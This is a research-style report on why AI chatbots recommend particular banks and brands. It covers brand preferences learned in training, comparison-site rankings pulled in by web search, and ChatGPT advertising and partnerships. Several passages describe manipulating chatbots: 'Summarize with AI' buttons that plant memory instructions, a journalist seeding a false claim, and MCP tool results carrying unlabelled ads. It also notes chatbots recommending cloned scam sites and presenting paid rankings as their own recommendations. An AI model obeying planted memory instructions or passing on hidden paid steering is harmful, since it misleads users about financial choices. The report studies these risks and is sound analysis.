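Parikh suspects that the models used as judges pass on their own brand preferences. GPT-4o had rated the pairs used to train Tulu 3, and DPO moved Tulu 3's choice towards GPT-4o's preferred brand by 8 points. But he found no clear shift in OLMo towards the brands preferred by the model in the equivalent role, and he had to use a newer GPT-4o than the one that rated Tulu's data. The timing is also uncertain, because the smaller OLMo 3 model's picks changed at a later stage of training when it generated its answers normally. All three open models come from the same lab,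 so commercial chatbots could acquire preferences differently.

If Parikh is right, a developer could check every training example that mentions a bank and still miss where the preference came from. The preference could also persist in chatbots that have web search. When he gave Claude Opus 5.5 access to search, it answered all 42 questions without searching.

### One real brand against nine invented ones

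Real brands differ in quality, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a name. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) addressed this by asking GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash to each pick one of ten skincare products for a 25-year-old programmer with oily skin. One product came from a real brand such as CeraVe, and the other nine had made-up brand names. All ten had the same price, ingredients, star rating and number of reviews.

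The index divides the real brand's share of recommendations by its fair share, which is 10% when there are ten products. A score of 1 means no preference, and 10 is the maximum. The real brand received the recommendation in all 670 valid trials, in both English and Chinese, so it scored 10. A smaller experiment with USB cables and batteries gave the same result.

The advantage mostly disappeared when a rival was better. When the invented brand had clearly better specifications in a head-to-head comparison, the models chose the real brand only 1.7 to 4.6% of the time, depending on the type of product. Even with the smallest single-feature improvement Chu and Hou tested, the invented brand won 64 to 80% of the time. They estimate that a rating 0.075 stars higher or a price 7.3% lower would give it an even chance.

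The models behind these averages differed widely. With a slightly higher rating, the invented brand beat the real one in 92% of GPT-4o-mini's trials and 83% of Gemini's, but only 22% of Claude's. Even with a much higher rating, it won only about 42% of Claude's trials.

With everything else equal, it is sensible to choose the real brand because a known company has a track record. That reason would be stronger for banks, since a bank nobody has heard of may be a scam. The models may also have been avoiding unfamiliar names, regardless of what they had learned about CeraVe. Chu and Hou argue against this because a small improvement was enough to overcome the real brand's advantage, and because Anker cables were harder to beat than Duracell batteries. But the models could both slightly penalise unknown names and prefer particular brands. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of how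 often a name appears in the training data from the effect of everything else the model learned about it.

This research did not test bank accounts. A closer test for banking would compare two real, insured banks that offer the same rate, where far more has been written about one than the other. Most customers also don't paste in a table of rates and fees. If the chatbot doesn't look these up, it has little to go on except what it learned about each bank in training.

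In Chu and Hou's tests, unsupported claims helped an invented brand nearly as much as real improvements did. When its description included a made-up clinical trial, the invented brand beat the real brand 73% of the time, about the same effect as 0.17 extra stars. When all nine invented brands made similar claims, the real brand won 94% of the time. The claims were in the product list given to the model, so the results show how models respond to marketing text in a prompt, not how the same text would affect them in pretraining.

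### American brands in American and Chinese models

In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) looked for national preferences with a method called ChoiceEval. They defined nine types of user, such as people on a budget or people who care about the environment, and had GPT-4o write 23 questions for each type on each of ten topics. In March 2025, working from Sweden, they put the 2,070 questions in English to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o then extracted up to five recommendations from each answer.

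For each user type, they took the logarithm of the number of American recommendations divided by the number from another region, adding 0.5 to both so that a zero wouldn't break the calculation. Averaging these and converting back gives the number of American recommendations for each one from the other region:

| Topic | Compared with | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
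| Electric cars | Asia | 2.4 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Hotel chains | Europe | 3.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| Running shoes | Asia | 7.2 | 6.8 | 9.1 |
| Weekend getaway cities | Europe | 5.5 | 47 | 0.37 |

Rienecker and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek leans less towards the United States than the two American models, but their results are mixed. DeepSeek had the smallest American lean in 9 of their 16 comparisons, and the largest in the comparison of American and Asian running shoe brands. The study included only one Chinese model, so there is no way to know whether the difference comes from its country of origin. All three models are also old.

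The benchmarks are debatable too. Rienecker and colleagues compared weekend getaway cities with the cities that most international travellers visit, which are mostly in Asia. A model may reasonably guess that someone writing in English is American, and few Americans go to Asia for a weekend.

They attribute the lean mainly to the amount of American text on the web, but they didn't test this explanation, and their topics didn't include banking. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) cites related research in finance that links bias in predictions about foreign markets to differences in the information available.

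### Banks that models can describe but don't suggest

Exposure to a bank's name in training data is not enough to make a chatbot suggest that bank. In Backbase's audit, chatbots accurately described nearly every institution when asked about it by name, but most institutions never came up otherwise.

Pretraining makes this gap less surprising. From an article that begins "Fulton Bank is based in Pennsylvania", a model learns what tends to come after "Fulton Bank". To suggest the bank when asked about good banks, it has to learn from text where the name comes after similar words. A model trained on a thousand articles about a bank's branches and earnings could therefore know a lot about the bank and still be unlikely to recommend it. An answer with room for only three names also leaves out the fourth most likely bank, however much the model has learned about it.

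*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* includes a test of this with Craftsman drills and L.L.Bean jackets. Neither brand appeared when the researchers asked for a cordless drill or a hiking jacket. When they described a realistic customer the brand might suit, such as a weekend hobbyist building things at home, Craftsman appeared in 35% of the answers and L.L.Bean in 5%. When they used phrases from the brands' marketing, the figures rose to 81% and 89%. The models had learned about both brands but rarely mentioned them in response to ordinary questions.

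Web search can produce the same gap if the pages a chatbot retrieves all list the same few banks. Training may also contribute. Backbase also tried Grok, which gave no verifiable citations but still produced the same five leading banks. This is weak evidence because about a quarter of Grok's answers failed.

### Asking for an unbiased answer

Telling a model to be fair does little. Zhi and colleagues tried four prompt changes, and the most effective, an instruction to treat every group fairly, lowered the Gini index by only 0.05 on average. Telling the model that it was "a fair recommender system" lowered it by 0.01.

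One likely reason is that the instruction doesn't specify which benchmark counts as fair. It also gives the model no new information about the products, so the answer still depends on the same learned associations.

Simply rewording the request doesn't help much either. Parikh tried two other wordings on 14 models, and the most commonly recommended brand stayed the same in at least 34 of 39 categories. Asking the model to pick from its own list changed the brand far more often, but only replaced one shared favourite with another.

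Giving the model relevant facts looks more promising. In Chu and Hou's study, models usually stopped favouring the famous brand when given evidence of a better product, and Craftsman reappeared in the answers when the prompt described the customer. A saver could paste in the current rates and conditions of several accounts and ask the chatbot to compare them. This makes the model rely less on what it learned about the brands in training, though the saver still has to find the accounts.

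### How money reaches the training text

Banks spend heavily on advertising and public relations, and some of that spending produces text. News sites turn press releases into stories, and other websites repeat statistics from sponsored surveys. If a developer trains a model on those pages, the bank has paid for some of the mentions that make the model more likely to name it.

The public relations agency 5WPR publishes one of the counts of bank brands and also sells AI visibility work, so it benefits when banks invest in it. Its head, Ronn Torossian, told Global Finance that banks that wait for proof before investing are taking a risk, much like companies that waited in the early days of search engines.

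It is unclear how much such spending achieves. In the study of drills, jackets and other products, brands that spent more on advertising tended to get more prominent recommendations. But advertising spending added almost nothing to the predictions once the researchers accounted for Google searches, online discussion and other measures of attention. Advertising may still help, because successful adverts lead people to search for a brand and talk about it, and the search and discussion figures would already include that effect.

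This route is also slow, because a campaign can't change a model's weights until the developer trains on the new pages, which may take months. If the campaign then changes the recommendations, it counts as paid steering, though the developer may not know that anyone paid for the text.

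## How web searches bring commission-paid rankings into answers

Web search can bring a new page into a chatbot's answer the same day it is published, much sooner than training can. That page may come from a site that earns money from the banks it ranks. This can happen without the chatbot company receiving any of that money or knowing about it.

### From the question to the shortlist

The most detailed account of how chatbots search comes from a study of home internet, a market that, like banking, has a few very large brands. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) put 651 questions about US internet providers to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days. They then sent the questions to ChatGPT and Gemini again through the companies' APIs, which show the searches each chatbot runs and, for ChatGPT, the full list of pages returned. The ChatGPT model was the small GPT-5.4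 nano, so the consumer app may behave differently.

ChatGPT turned each question into about four searches, which kept only 43% of the question's words. It added the current year to 23% of its searches. In 28%, it added a brand that the user hadn't mentioned, compared with only 5% for Gemini. Brands that ChatGPT recommended without web access appeared in its searches 67% of the time, compared with 11% for other brands. A question about the best savings account could therefore lead to a search for Ally's rates and return pages about Ally, partly because the model already associated Ally with savings accounts.

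ChatGPT retrieved an average of 26 pages per question and cited three of them. It cited 44% of the pages its search ranked first, but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. For the same searches, 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50, although about half came from websites that did appear there. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) also found that Google Search and Gemini use substantially different sources.

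Pages received more citations when their title and one of their paragraphs closely matched the questions people asked. Among pages on the same website, a paragraph match that was one standard deviation closer was associated with 15.5% more citations. This probably helps comparison sites, which publish articles with titles such as "Best Banks of 2026".

The chatbot then writes its shortlist, where it can present another site's ranking as its own recommendation. Suppose an article lists ten savings accounts and the chatbot takes only the first three, writing "The best savings accounts are from A, B and C". The reader can't see how the site chose the ten or why it put A first.

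Chatbots don't cite every page they retrieve, even when a link would help the reader. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's searches often returned comparison pages, but ChatGPT rarely cited them. Their odds of being cited were about a third of those for other pages at the same position in the search results. A comparison site could therefore influence an answer that links only to a bank's own website, so citation counts may understate these sites' influence.

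### Which sites chatbots cite about banks

Backbase counted 32,364 citations in ChatGPT's and Claude's answers to its questions about US banks. It left out Gemini, whose links didn't reveal where they led. Three sites that publish rankings of financial products supplied 20.5% of the citations: Forbes (8.5%), NerdWallet (7.1%) and Bankrate (4.9%). The websites of Capital One, Chase and the other banks that chatbots often name supplied another 13.4%.

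Backbase also stresses that only 0.2% of citations went to the website of the institution it was auditing. That share is low mostly because even a frequently cited bank was the audited institution in only one of the 82 audits. Dividing 13.4% by 82 gives about 0.16%, so the 0.2% figure doesn't show that chatbots ignore banks' websites.

5WPR reported much more concentrated citations after putting 31,500 questions to five AI services between January and May 2026. Bankrate, Investopedia and Wikipedia supplied 68% of the citations, while banks' own websites supplied less than 7%.

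The two studies' results differ even more than 68% and 20.5% suggest, because only Bankrate is in both groups of three. The other two sites that 5WPR names, Investopedia and Wikipedia, are not in Backbase's top ten, where the tenth site had 2% of citations. So 5WPR's three sites can't have supplied more than about 9% of the citations in Backbase's data.

The questions may explain part of this. Backbase mostly asked which bank was best for something, which rankings answer directly. 5W (2026) lists questions about deposits, lending, credit, wealth and small businesses in its press release. 5WPR also describes answers about safety that mentioned failed banks, such as Silicon Valley Bank, as warnings. Wikipedia is a natural source for information about failed banks, though it doesn't rank savings accounts.

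Citation counts also depend on which chatbots are included. 5WPR included Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, but Backbase's citation count did not. In the home internet study, Gemini cited about ten pages per answer and ChatGPT two, while Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers. Internet providers' own websites received 64% of ChatGPT's citations and 17% of Gemini's. A citation total across several chatbots therefore mainly reflects the ones that cite the most pages.

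5WPR's figures are also less precise than they look. According to Global Finance's *Why Most Banks Are Losing the AI Search War*, the agency doesn't present its index as an exact count from the AI companies' query logs, which outsiders can't see. 5WPR's *Banks AI Visibility Index 2026* (2026), a separate study, gives "modeled" estimates and reaches different conclusions. It lists a Reddit forum as the most heavily weighted source for consumer banking, although Reddit isn't among the three sites that supposedly supply 68% of citations. JPMorgan Chase's share of consumer banking citations is 28.4% in the larger study and 7.8% in this one.

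Backbase's count deserves more weight because the company publishes its questions and the number of citations behind its percentages. But both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, and the 5WPR index advises banks to earn places in NerdWallet's and Bankrate's "best of" lists.

More limited evidence also suggests that comparison sites are important. TechIntelPro's *Fintel Report Affiliates Dominate AI Financial Search* summarises an industry report in which sites that earn affiliate commission supplied over 60% of the financial content in AI answers. In Australia, Bain's *How AI Rewrites the Rules of Brand Discoverability in Banking* found that chatbots used banks' own websites as well as comparison sites.

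### How comparison sites earn their money

NerdWallet is free to use. It had revenue of $836.6 million in 2025, according to its *Form 10-K*, the annual filing with the US securities regulator. Most of this came from referral fees, customer leads and other payments from partners such as banks, lenders and insurers.

The same filing states that placement on the site and pricing agreements with partners don't affect NerdWallet's reviews and ratings. But NerdWallet's *How We Make Money* says payments may influence which products it reviews and where they appear. Bankrate's *Advertiser Disclosure* also says payments may affect the order of products within a category, and that the site doesn't include every company. Bankrate's *Editorial Guidelines* add that advertisers don't pay the editorial team directly and that their payments don't influence reviews.

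These statements can all be true, because a reviewer can honestly rate every account on a list that leaves out a better one. The effect on a chatbot's answer depends on which part of the page it uses. The sites say payments don't affect their ratings, and if that is right, a chatbot that relied on the ratings would avoid the problem. A chatbot that copied the names on the list, or their order, might pass on the effect of a payment.

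The rules also vary by product. NerdWallet says on its website that payments may affect which products it highlights, but it exempts mortgages and other home loans from this statement. In *The honest answer to “How do you make money?”*, Bankrate promises to rank competing lenders only by the cost of their offers, and says that most rate comparison sites have an incentive to steer people towards certain products. Bankrate is promoting its own service, but it has little reason to invent a problem that could make people distrust comparison sites in general.

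All of this relies on companies describing themselves accurately, but a site could break its own promises. In 2020, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the comparison site LendEDU had done so.

Chatbots also send comparison sites visitors who generate revenue. In its shareholder letter for the fourth quarter of 2025, NerdWallet said that revenue from chatbot referrals was growing rapidly while its traffic from ordinary search results was declining. According to an earnings call summary on the trading platform Webull, chatbot traffic was still a small part of the business in 2026, but the chief executive said that these visitors were extremely keen to buy. NerdWallet therefore has a growing financial reason to write pages that chatbots will retrieve.

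### What a commission could do to the answer

If a higher commission moves a bank up a comparison site's list, a chatbot that retrieves the list may start to name that bank. If the user then goes straight to the bank without using the site's link, the site may earn nothing, but its ranking has still influenced the choice.

The effect would probably be larger for a bank that the model's training data barely covered. Chen and Koudas repeated their study with small business-software companies. When ChatGPT cited a third-party page that named one of these companies, the odds that its answer also named the company were about 40 times as high as when it cited no such page. For the large internet providers, the odds were about four times as high.

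Suppose ChatGPT has a 5% chance of naming a particular bank, or odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.2, the exact figure for the internet providers, raises the chance to 18%. Multiplying by 39.7, the figure for the software companies, raises it to 68%. The real effect of adding a page could be much smaller, because a good product may attract both favourable pages and recommendations. Still, a place on a comparison site probably helps an unknown bank more than it helps Chase. Customers could benefit if the unknown bank has the better account.

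Marketers already see commission as a way to get into chatbots' answers. The report that TechIntelPro summarises advises financial companies to strengthen their affiliate relationships so that they remain visible to people who use AI, but it doesn't show that paying more commission achieves this.

Backbase argues that chatbots repeat these rankings without explaining the method behind them or labelling sponsored placements. It doesn't count how many answers leave out a disclosure, and nobody else seems to have measured this either. But omissions are likely, because NerdWallet's and Bankrate's disclosures describe the site as a whole and so are unlikely to be in the paragraph that best matches a question about savings rates. If the chatbot uses a page without citing it, the reader also has no link to follow and may never learn that the answer drew on that site.

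Repeating the disclosure would help only a little. A reader told that "This site receives money from some of the companies it lists" still can't tell whether the first-listed bank paid for its position. A chatbot could check the list of partners that NerdWallet publishes, but a bank can be a partner and also have the best account.

### How much the retrieved pages change the names

A page can influence an answer only if the chatbot searches the web. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) asked three AI models Italian questions about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty. When web search was available, GPT-5.5 used it 98% of the time and Gemini 3.6 Flash only 44%.

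Web search didn't weaken the overall preference for well-known brands. With search on, a brand that people looked up ten times as often on Google appeared in 0.89 more answers per hundred, compared to 0.87 more with search off. Web pages may favour much the same brands that chatbots favour from memory, or the searches themselves may bring the familiar brands back.

That average doesn't rule out an effect on which brands appear. Monaco and colleagues compared pairs of answers to the same question and found that when the searches were more alike, the brands named also tended to be more alike. For GPT-5.5, this link was nearly as strong for brands as for web pages, and it remained when the researchers removed brand names from the searches before comparing them. In 36% of the mentions they checked, the brand's name appeared only on pages the brand didn't own. These findings are consistent with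 third-party pages influencing which brands the model names, though the model could also have searched for a brand it was already going to recommend.

In the home internet study, by contrast, when ChatGPT mentioned a brand the user hadn't named, it cited no page for that mention 46% of the time. Some of these names probably came from the model's training data, and others may have come from pages it retrieved but didn't cite.

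Chen and Koudas also ran controlled experiments on the final step, when the model writes its answer from the sources. They gave the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini eight real sources for each of 100 questions and rotated each source through every position. ChatGPT's model cited the same source 60% of the time when it came first and 43% when it came last. For Gemini's model, position made almost no difference. A comparison site at the top of ChatGPT's search results is therefore more likely to be cited than if the same page ranked lower.

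Another experiment showed that a brand name can change how ChatGPT's model ranks products with identical descriptions. The researchers told the model that they had assigned the names at random and that the names carried no information, but the same description still reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. A familiar name didn't always help. The cable company Spectrum's chance of reaching the top three was 33 percentage points lower when the researchers showed the brand names than when they hid them. If the same effect applies to banks, a high place on a comparison site may do little for a bank whose name lowers its ranking in the model's answers.

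None of these experiments tested whether the order of a comparison list changes which banks a chatbot recommends, which is the step that matters most for commissions. A researcher could test this by swapping the second and eighth banks in a real ranking of savings accounts and giving each version to a chatbot many times. If the chatbot named each bank more often when it was second than when it was eighth, that would show that order affects its recommendations. The test would not show whether commission had changed the order of any real list.

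### Pages written for chatbots

A company can also write its own pages for chatbots to find. Agencies often recommend adding a list of frequently asked questions, but in the home internet study, Chen and Koudas found that pages with such a list had no advantage over other pages on the same website. Across all websites, pages with a list had 18% more citations than pages without one, because websites that chatbots cite often for other reasons are also more likely to have these lists.

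Rewriting a page in a more persuasive style didn't raise its ranking much either. Monaco and colleagues had models rank five real product pages, then rewrote one page in three ways while keeping all its facts. On average, the rewrites moved it up by only 0.02 places. Replacing the real brand and product names with invented ones moved it down by 0.44 places.

Chu and Hou gave an invented skincare brand a made-up clinical trial and found that false claims can be more powerful than a change of style. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes how a BBC journalist tricked ChatGPT into telling other users that he was a champion hot dog eater. A false claim about the best savings account is probably harder to plant, since thousands of pages already discuss the subject. A little-known investment product might be an easier target.

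Web searches can also bring fake websites into answers. Landymore reports a test by the company Podqi, which asked chatbots where to buy products from 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky websites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that showed one, 57% recommended it as a place to shop and only 9% warned against it. The test covered shops, and most questions already named the brand, so it doesn't measure how often chatbots recommend a bad bank. The danger for bank customers is that a chatbot recommends a good bank but links to a copy of its website. Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found that ChatGPT had recommended cloned shopping sites designed to steal people's banking details.

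### Buttons that plant a memory

Some companies try to influence the chatbot's memory of a user as well as the pages it finds. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes websites with a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opens the visitor's chatbot with a prewritten request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the chatbot saves that instruction, it may favour the company weeks later.

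Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI chatbots in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. Free software makes such buttons easy to add to a website. The industries included finance, but Microsoft doesn't name the companies. Its one detailed financial example is a request for chatbots to remember a blog as the "go-to source" for cryptocurrency and finance. The report provides no evidence that any particular bank, card company or fund manager has done this.

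Microsoft's count of attempts also doesn't show how well the method works. The company found that success varied between chatbots and over time, but it doesn't report how many people clicked, how many chatbots saved the instruction or how many recommendations changed. In several cases, after Microsoft added protections to its own chatbot, Copilot, its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

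A planted memory affects only one user's answers, so it would not show up in the counts of bank brands. In most chatbots, users can check their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise.

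## What chatbot companies are paid for: advertisements, referrals and partnerships

Chatbot companies, like comparison sites, now take money from financial businesses. The best-documented case is advertising in ChatGPT.

### How financial ads reached ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced on 16 January that the company would test ads in the United States. The ads would appear below answers for adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. The test began on 9 February, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Both posts ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". Neither mentioned finance, but the changelog in *Ad policies* shows that the company also blocked ads by default in conversations about financial advice.

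OpenAI lifted that block in April. A spokesperson said the company still wasn't showing ads widely in financial conversations, according to Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*. Her example of an acceptable ad was one for a budgeting or financial education tool, shown to someone who had asked a broad question about money. In May OpenAI confirmed that financial companies had joined the pilot. Sheena, in *OpenAI is allowing financial services brands into the ChatGPT ads pilot*, reported seeing ads from the share-trading app Robinhood and the comparison site BestMoney, which offer more than budgeting tools.

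In July OpenAI specified which financial products companies could advertise. Under the 20 November 2026 version of the policy, it may approve US advertisers case by case to promote deposit accounts, credit cards, insurance, mortgages, car loans, personal loans, investing services, payments, financial planning and credit monitoring. It bans ads for credit repair, debt settlement and alternative investments such as gold bars. Outside the United States, it prohibits ads for financial services unless it has approved them.

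The rules on who can advertise are separate from the rules on where ads can appear. OpenAI doesn't allow ads in conversations that reveal serious financial hardship, and it relies on automated systems to identify them. Someone comparing savings accounts may therefore see a bank's ad, but someone who has just said they can't pay the rent shouldn't.

The older announcements are now a poor guide to these rules. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* noted in August that the February post still said ads would not appear near regulated topics, although the policy had changed four months earlier.

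OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. More than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns by 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

### What a bank buys

Advertisers in ChatGPT write "context hints", short descriptions of the conversations where they want to appear, instead of bidding on exact search terms. OpenAI's software matches these hints to chats. When several ads qualify, OpenAI holds an auction, which *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes as second-price and weighted by relevance.

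In the simplest version of such an auction, each ad's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance. Suppose Bank A bids $4 a click with a relevance of 0.5, and Bank B bids $3 with a relevance of 0.9. The scores are 2.0 and 2.7, so Bank B wins despite the lower bid. It pays just enough per click to match Bank A's score. That price is 2.0 divided by Bank B's relevance of 0.9, or about $2.22. OpenAI's real formula may include other factors.

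Relevance here means how well the ad fits the conversation, so an ad for an account paying 1% is as relevant to a question about savings as an ad for one paying 4%. OpenAI requires ads to be truthful, but a truthful ad can promote a bad account. The company also says that an ad isn't an endorsement.

In September OpenAI added a statement that it may refuse ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position. It could therefore reject ads from a company that competes with one of its partners, though there is no sign that it has done this to a financial company.

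### How often ads appear on money questions

The clearest figure for finance comes from SE Ranking, which sells software for tracking ads in chatbots. In July, the company put 50,006 commercial questions to ChatGPT, about 2,500 on each of 20 subjects (Deda, 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*). Ads appeared on 15.2% of the finance questions, compared with 25.9% overall. Robinhood had 52% of the finance ads.

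Google's AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, showed ads on 44.7% of finance questions in SE Ranking's earlier study. But Search Engine Journal notes that SE Ranking had originally chosen the search terms because they were likely to trigger ads on Google, so the result doesn't mean Google shows three times as many finance ads in general.

SoFi led a count made at almost the same time by Evertune, which sells ChatGPT ad campaigns. Evertune's *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising* covers about 2 million answers from 22 July to 19 August. SoFi had 32% of the finance ads, and BestMoney came second. Robinson's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (2026) found that a month or two earlier BestMoney had five times as many ads on finance questions as the next advertiser, Chime. Robinhood led one summer count and SoFi the other probably because the counts used different questions. Neither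 count is much help in predicting who will lead next year.

Evertune doesn't give an ad rate for finance, but its numbers allow a rough estimate. SoFi had 16,898 ads in total. If nearly all of them appeared on finance questions, ChatGPT showed about 53,000 finance ads. A fifth of Evertune's questions were about finance, which suggests about 400,000 finance answers and an ad rate of 13%, close to SE Ranking's 15%.

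Wording also makes a big difference to how often ads appear. Across all five of Evertune's subjects, ads appeared in 72% of answers to questions with shopping phrases such as "best deals", but in only 13% of answers to questions about quality, such as which personal loan company has the best customer service.

Income may also affect who sees ads. Four academic researchers set up 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts representing people of different incomes and ethnic groups, and collected 3,602 ads. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the odds of seeing an ad fell by 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income. At that rate, an account with an income $50,000 higher would have about 36% of the odds (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Three of the researchers also discuss the audit in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa,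 2026). If the pattern holds for financial ads, people with less money see more of them, and they are also the people a bad loan hurts most.

Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner's finance conversions*, reports that ChatGPT ads already bring in more than 1% of the finance customers that BestMoney's owner counts. BestMoney adds a second commercial interest, because it pays OpenAI for the ad and then sends the reader to its own comparison of financial products. OpenAI requires such advertisers to disclose, before they collect personal information, that another company will provide the product.

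### The promise that ads don't change answers

In its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers can't shape or rank answers. It also says that it labels every ad and keeps it apart from the answer, and that by default the model can't see the ad. If all this is true, a bank that buys an ad gets only a slot under the answer.

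Outsiders have checked where the ads appear, and each of the 12,974 that SE Ranking collected was a single sponsored card below the answer. The promise that advertisers don't influence the answer is much harder to check, and no published study seems to have tested it.

SE Ranking's best evidence on whether ads influence answers is that ChatGPT mentioned the advertiser in only 4.4% of the answers shown above its ad, and cited its website in 3.6%. Deda concludes that paying for an ad rarely gets a company into the answer. That makes crude paid steering unlikely, since a company that could buy its way into answers would surely appear in more of them. But a smaller effect is still possible, because SE Ranking doesn't know how often ChatGPT would have mentioned these companies without the ads. If the rate would have been 2%, advertising more than doubled their mentions, whereas if it would have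 been 6%, advertising reduced them. SE Ranking also gives only an average over all 20 subjects, and many of the ads were for comparison sites or for products with little connection to the question.

OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, and when personalisation is on, the signals it uses can include ChatGPT's own replies. An answer that recommends SoFi could therefore lead to a SoFi ad, so even a strong correlation between ads and answers wouldn't prove that ads influence answers.

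Free ChatGPT users can turn ads off if they accept lower message limits. A tester could ask the same questions from free accounts with and without ads and compare the banks recommended. This would detect an influence that applies only when ads are on, but it would miss one that OpenAI had built into the model for all users.

OpenAI is bringing in outside companies to check parts of its ad business for advertisers. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it is working on pilots with DoubleVerify and IAS to evaluate "brand suitability", meaning whether an ad appears beside a conversation that the advertiser is comfortable with. Other partners measure whether ads produce sales. None of the pilots checks whether the recommendation above the ad was independent, which would matter more to a saver.

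Ads are also not completely separate from ChatGPT's answers, even though they appear in a card below them. A user can choose "Ask ChatGPT" on an ad, which shows the ad to the model so that it can answer questions about it. If chat history is switched on, ChatGPT can refer to that conversation later. OpenAI says advertisers don't influence these answers either, but the user has now brought the ad's text into the conversation.

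OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published in September, describes a test of "Sponsored Agents", where someone who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an AI agent that the advertiser sponsors. A bank's agent would presumably recommend the bank's own accounts, much as a salesperson in a branch would. That is fine if customers understand whom they are talking to, but they might not, because they would only have moved from one chat to another in the same app.

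### Intuit pays OpenAI, and its offers appear in ChatGPT

The most important financial partnership on record is between OpenAI and Intuit, which owns TurboTax and Credit Karma. In November 2025, OpenAI announced a multi-year agreement under which Intuit pays it more than $100 million to use its models in Intuit's own products (OpenAI, 2025). Reports differ on whether that figure covers one year or the whole contract. *Intuit Reaches Multiyear Deal with OpenAI* (Bramwell, 2025) gives it as an annual payment, whereas *Intuit to Spend Over $100 Million on OpenAI Models in New Deal* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) describes spending on a multi-year contract. OpenAI's announcement mentions no annual rate, so the contract total is the safer reading.

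The same partnership put Intuit's apps inside ChatGPT. Credit Karma's app is now available there to logged-in US users on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. Intuit says the app shows people personalised offers for credit cards and loans, so these offers appear even on plans that have no ads.

This partnership could change which cards a customer is recommended even if it doesn't change the text ChatGPT writes. Credit Karma is a marketplace, so it can only offer cards from the companies on it. If ChatGPT opens the app when someone asks for a credit card, all other cards are already excluded. The consulting firm Oliver Wyman points out in *Will AI agents separate banks from their customers?* that Credit Karma then influences which of the remaining offers the customer sees. Neither company's announcement explains when ChatGPT would bring up Credit Karma rather than a rival.

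The app may still be useful for avoiding rejected applications. Intuit says the app favours cards that the customer is likely to be approved for, which a chatbot can't judge without seeing the person's credit record. But the cards it favours aren't necessarily the cheapest ones the customer could get.

Intuit also advertises in ChatGPT. Its accounting software, QuickBooks, had more ads than any other brand in SE Ranking's technology questions and came first for business software in Evertune's count. Intuit is therefore OpenAI's customer, app partner and advertiser. If ChatGPT recommended QuickBooks unusually often, an outsider couldn't tell whether any of these relationships was the cause or QuickBooks was just the best-known accounting software.

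### Referral fees and linked accounts

Neither announcement mentions a referral fee to OpenAI for cards that ChatGPT users get through Credit Karma. Oliver Wyman, a firm that advises banks, predicts that OpenAI and the marketplaces will "almost certainly" want payment for sending customers to apps, but it gives no example of such a fee.

A referral fee could earn OpenAI more than an ad. ChatGPT's first ads cost $60 per thousand views, or 6 cents each. Suppose, using invented figures, that a card marketplace paid OpenAI $40 for every approved application, and that 2% of the people who opened the marketplace's app got a card. Each opening would then earn OpenAI 80 cents, about 13 times as much as an ad view. OpenAI would have a strong reason to open the app for as many people as possible, and the separation between ads and answers would not prevent this.

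Some customers link their bank accounts to ChatGPT, which could improve its recommendations by showing, for example, that someone keeps $20,000 in an account that pays no interest. Linking could also make that person more valuable to a bank that wants new customers. OpenAI's list of the information it uses to choose ads doesn't include linked accounts, but it does include memories and past chats, in which people who ask about money tend to mention how much they have.

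### Ads inside the tools that a chatbot reads

Some paid content reaches the model itself. Chatbots can connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for requesting data from other companies' servers. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measured ads that some of these servers place in their results. A model that requests a list of products from such a server could receive an ad with the list and use both in its answer.

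OpenAI's ad policy doesn't solve this problem, because the tool's owner sells the ad. Earlier research that *Ads for Agents* cites found that a "Sponsored" label makes an AI agent less likely to choose the labelled item, so a tool's owner who wanted the ad to work would have a reason to leave the label off. The study isn't about banks, but a price comparison tool for savings accounts could work the same way. Paid steering could then change an answer's wording and ranking, even if the chatbot company received nothing and kept its own ads separate.

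### Banks as customers and shareholders

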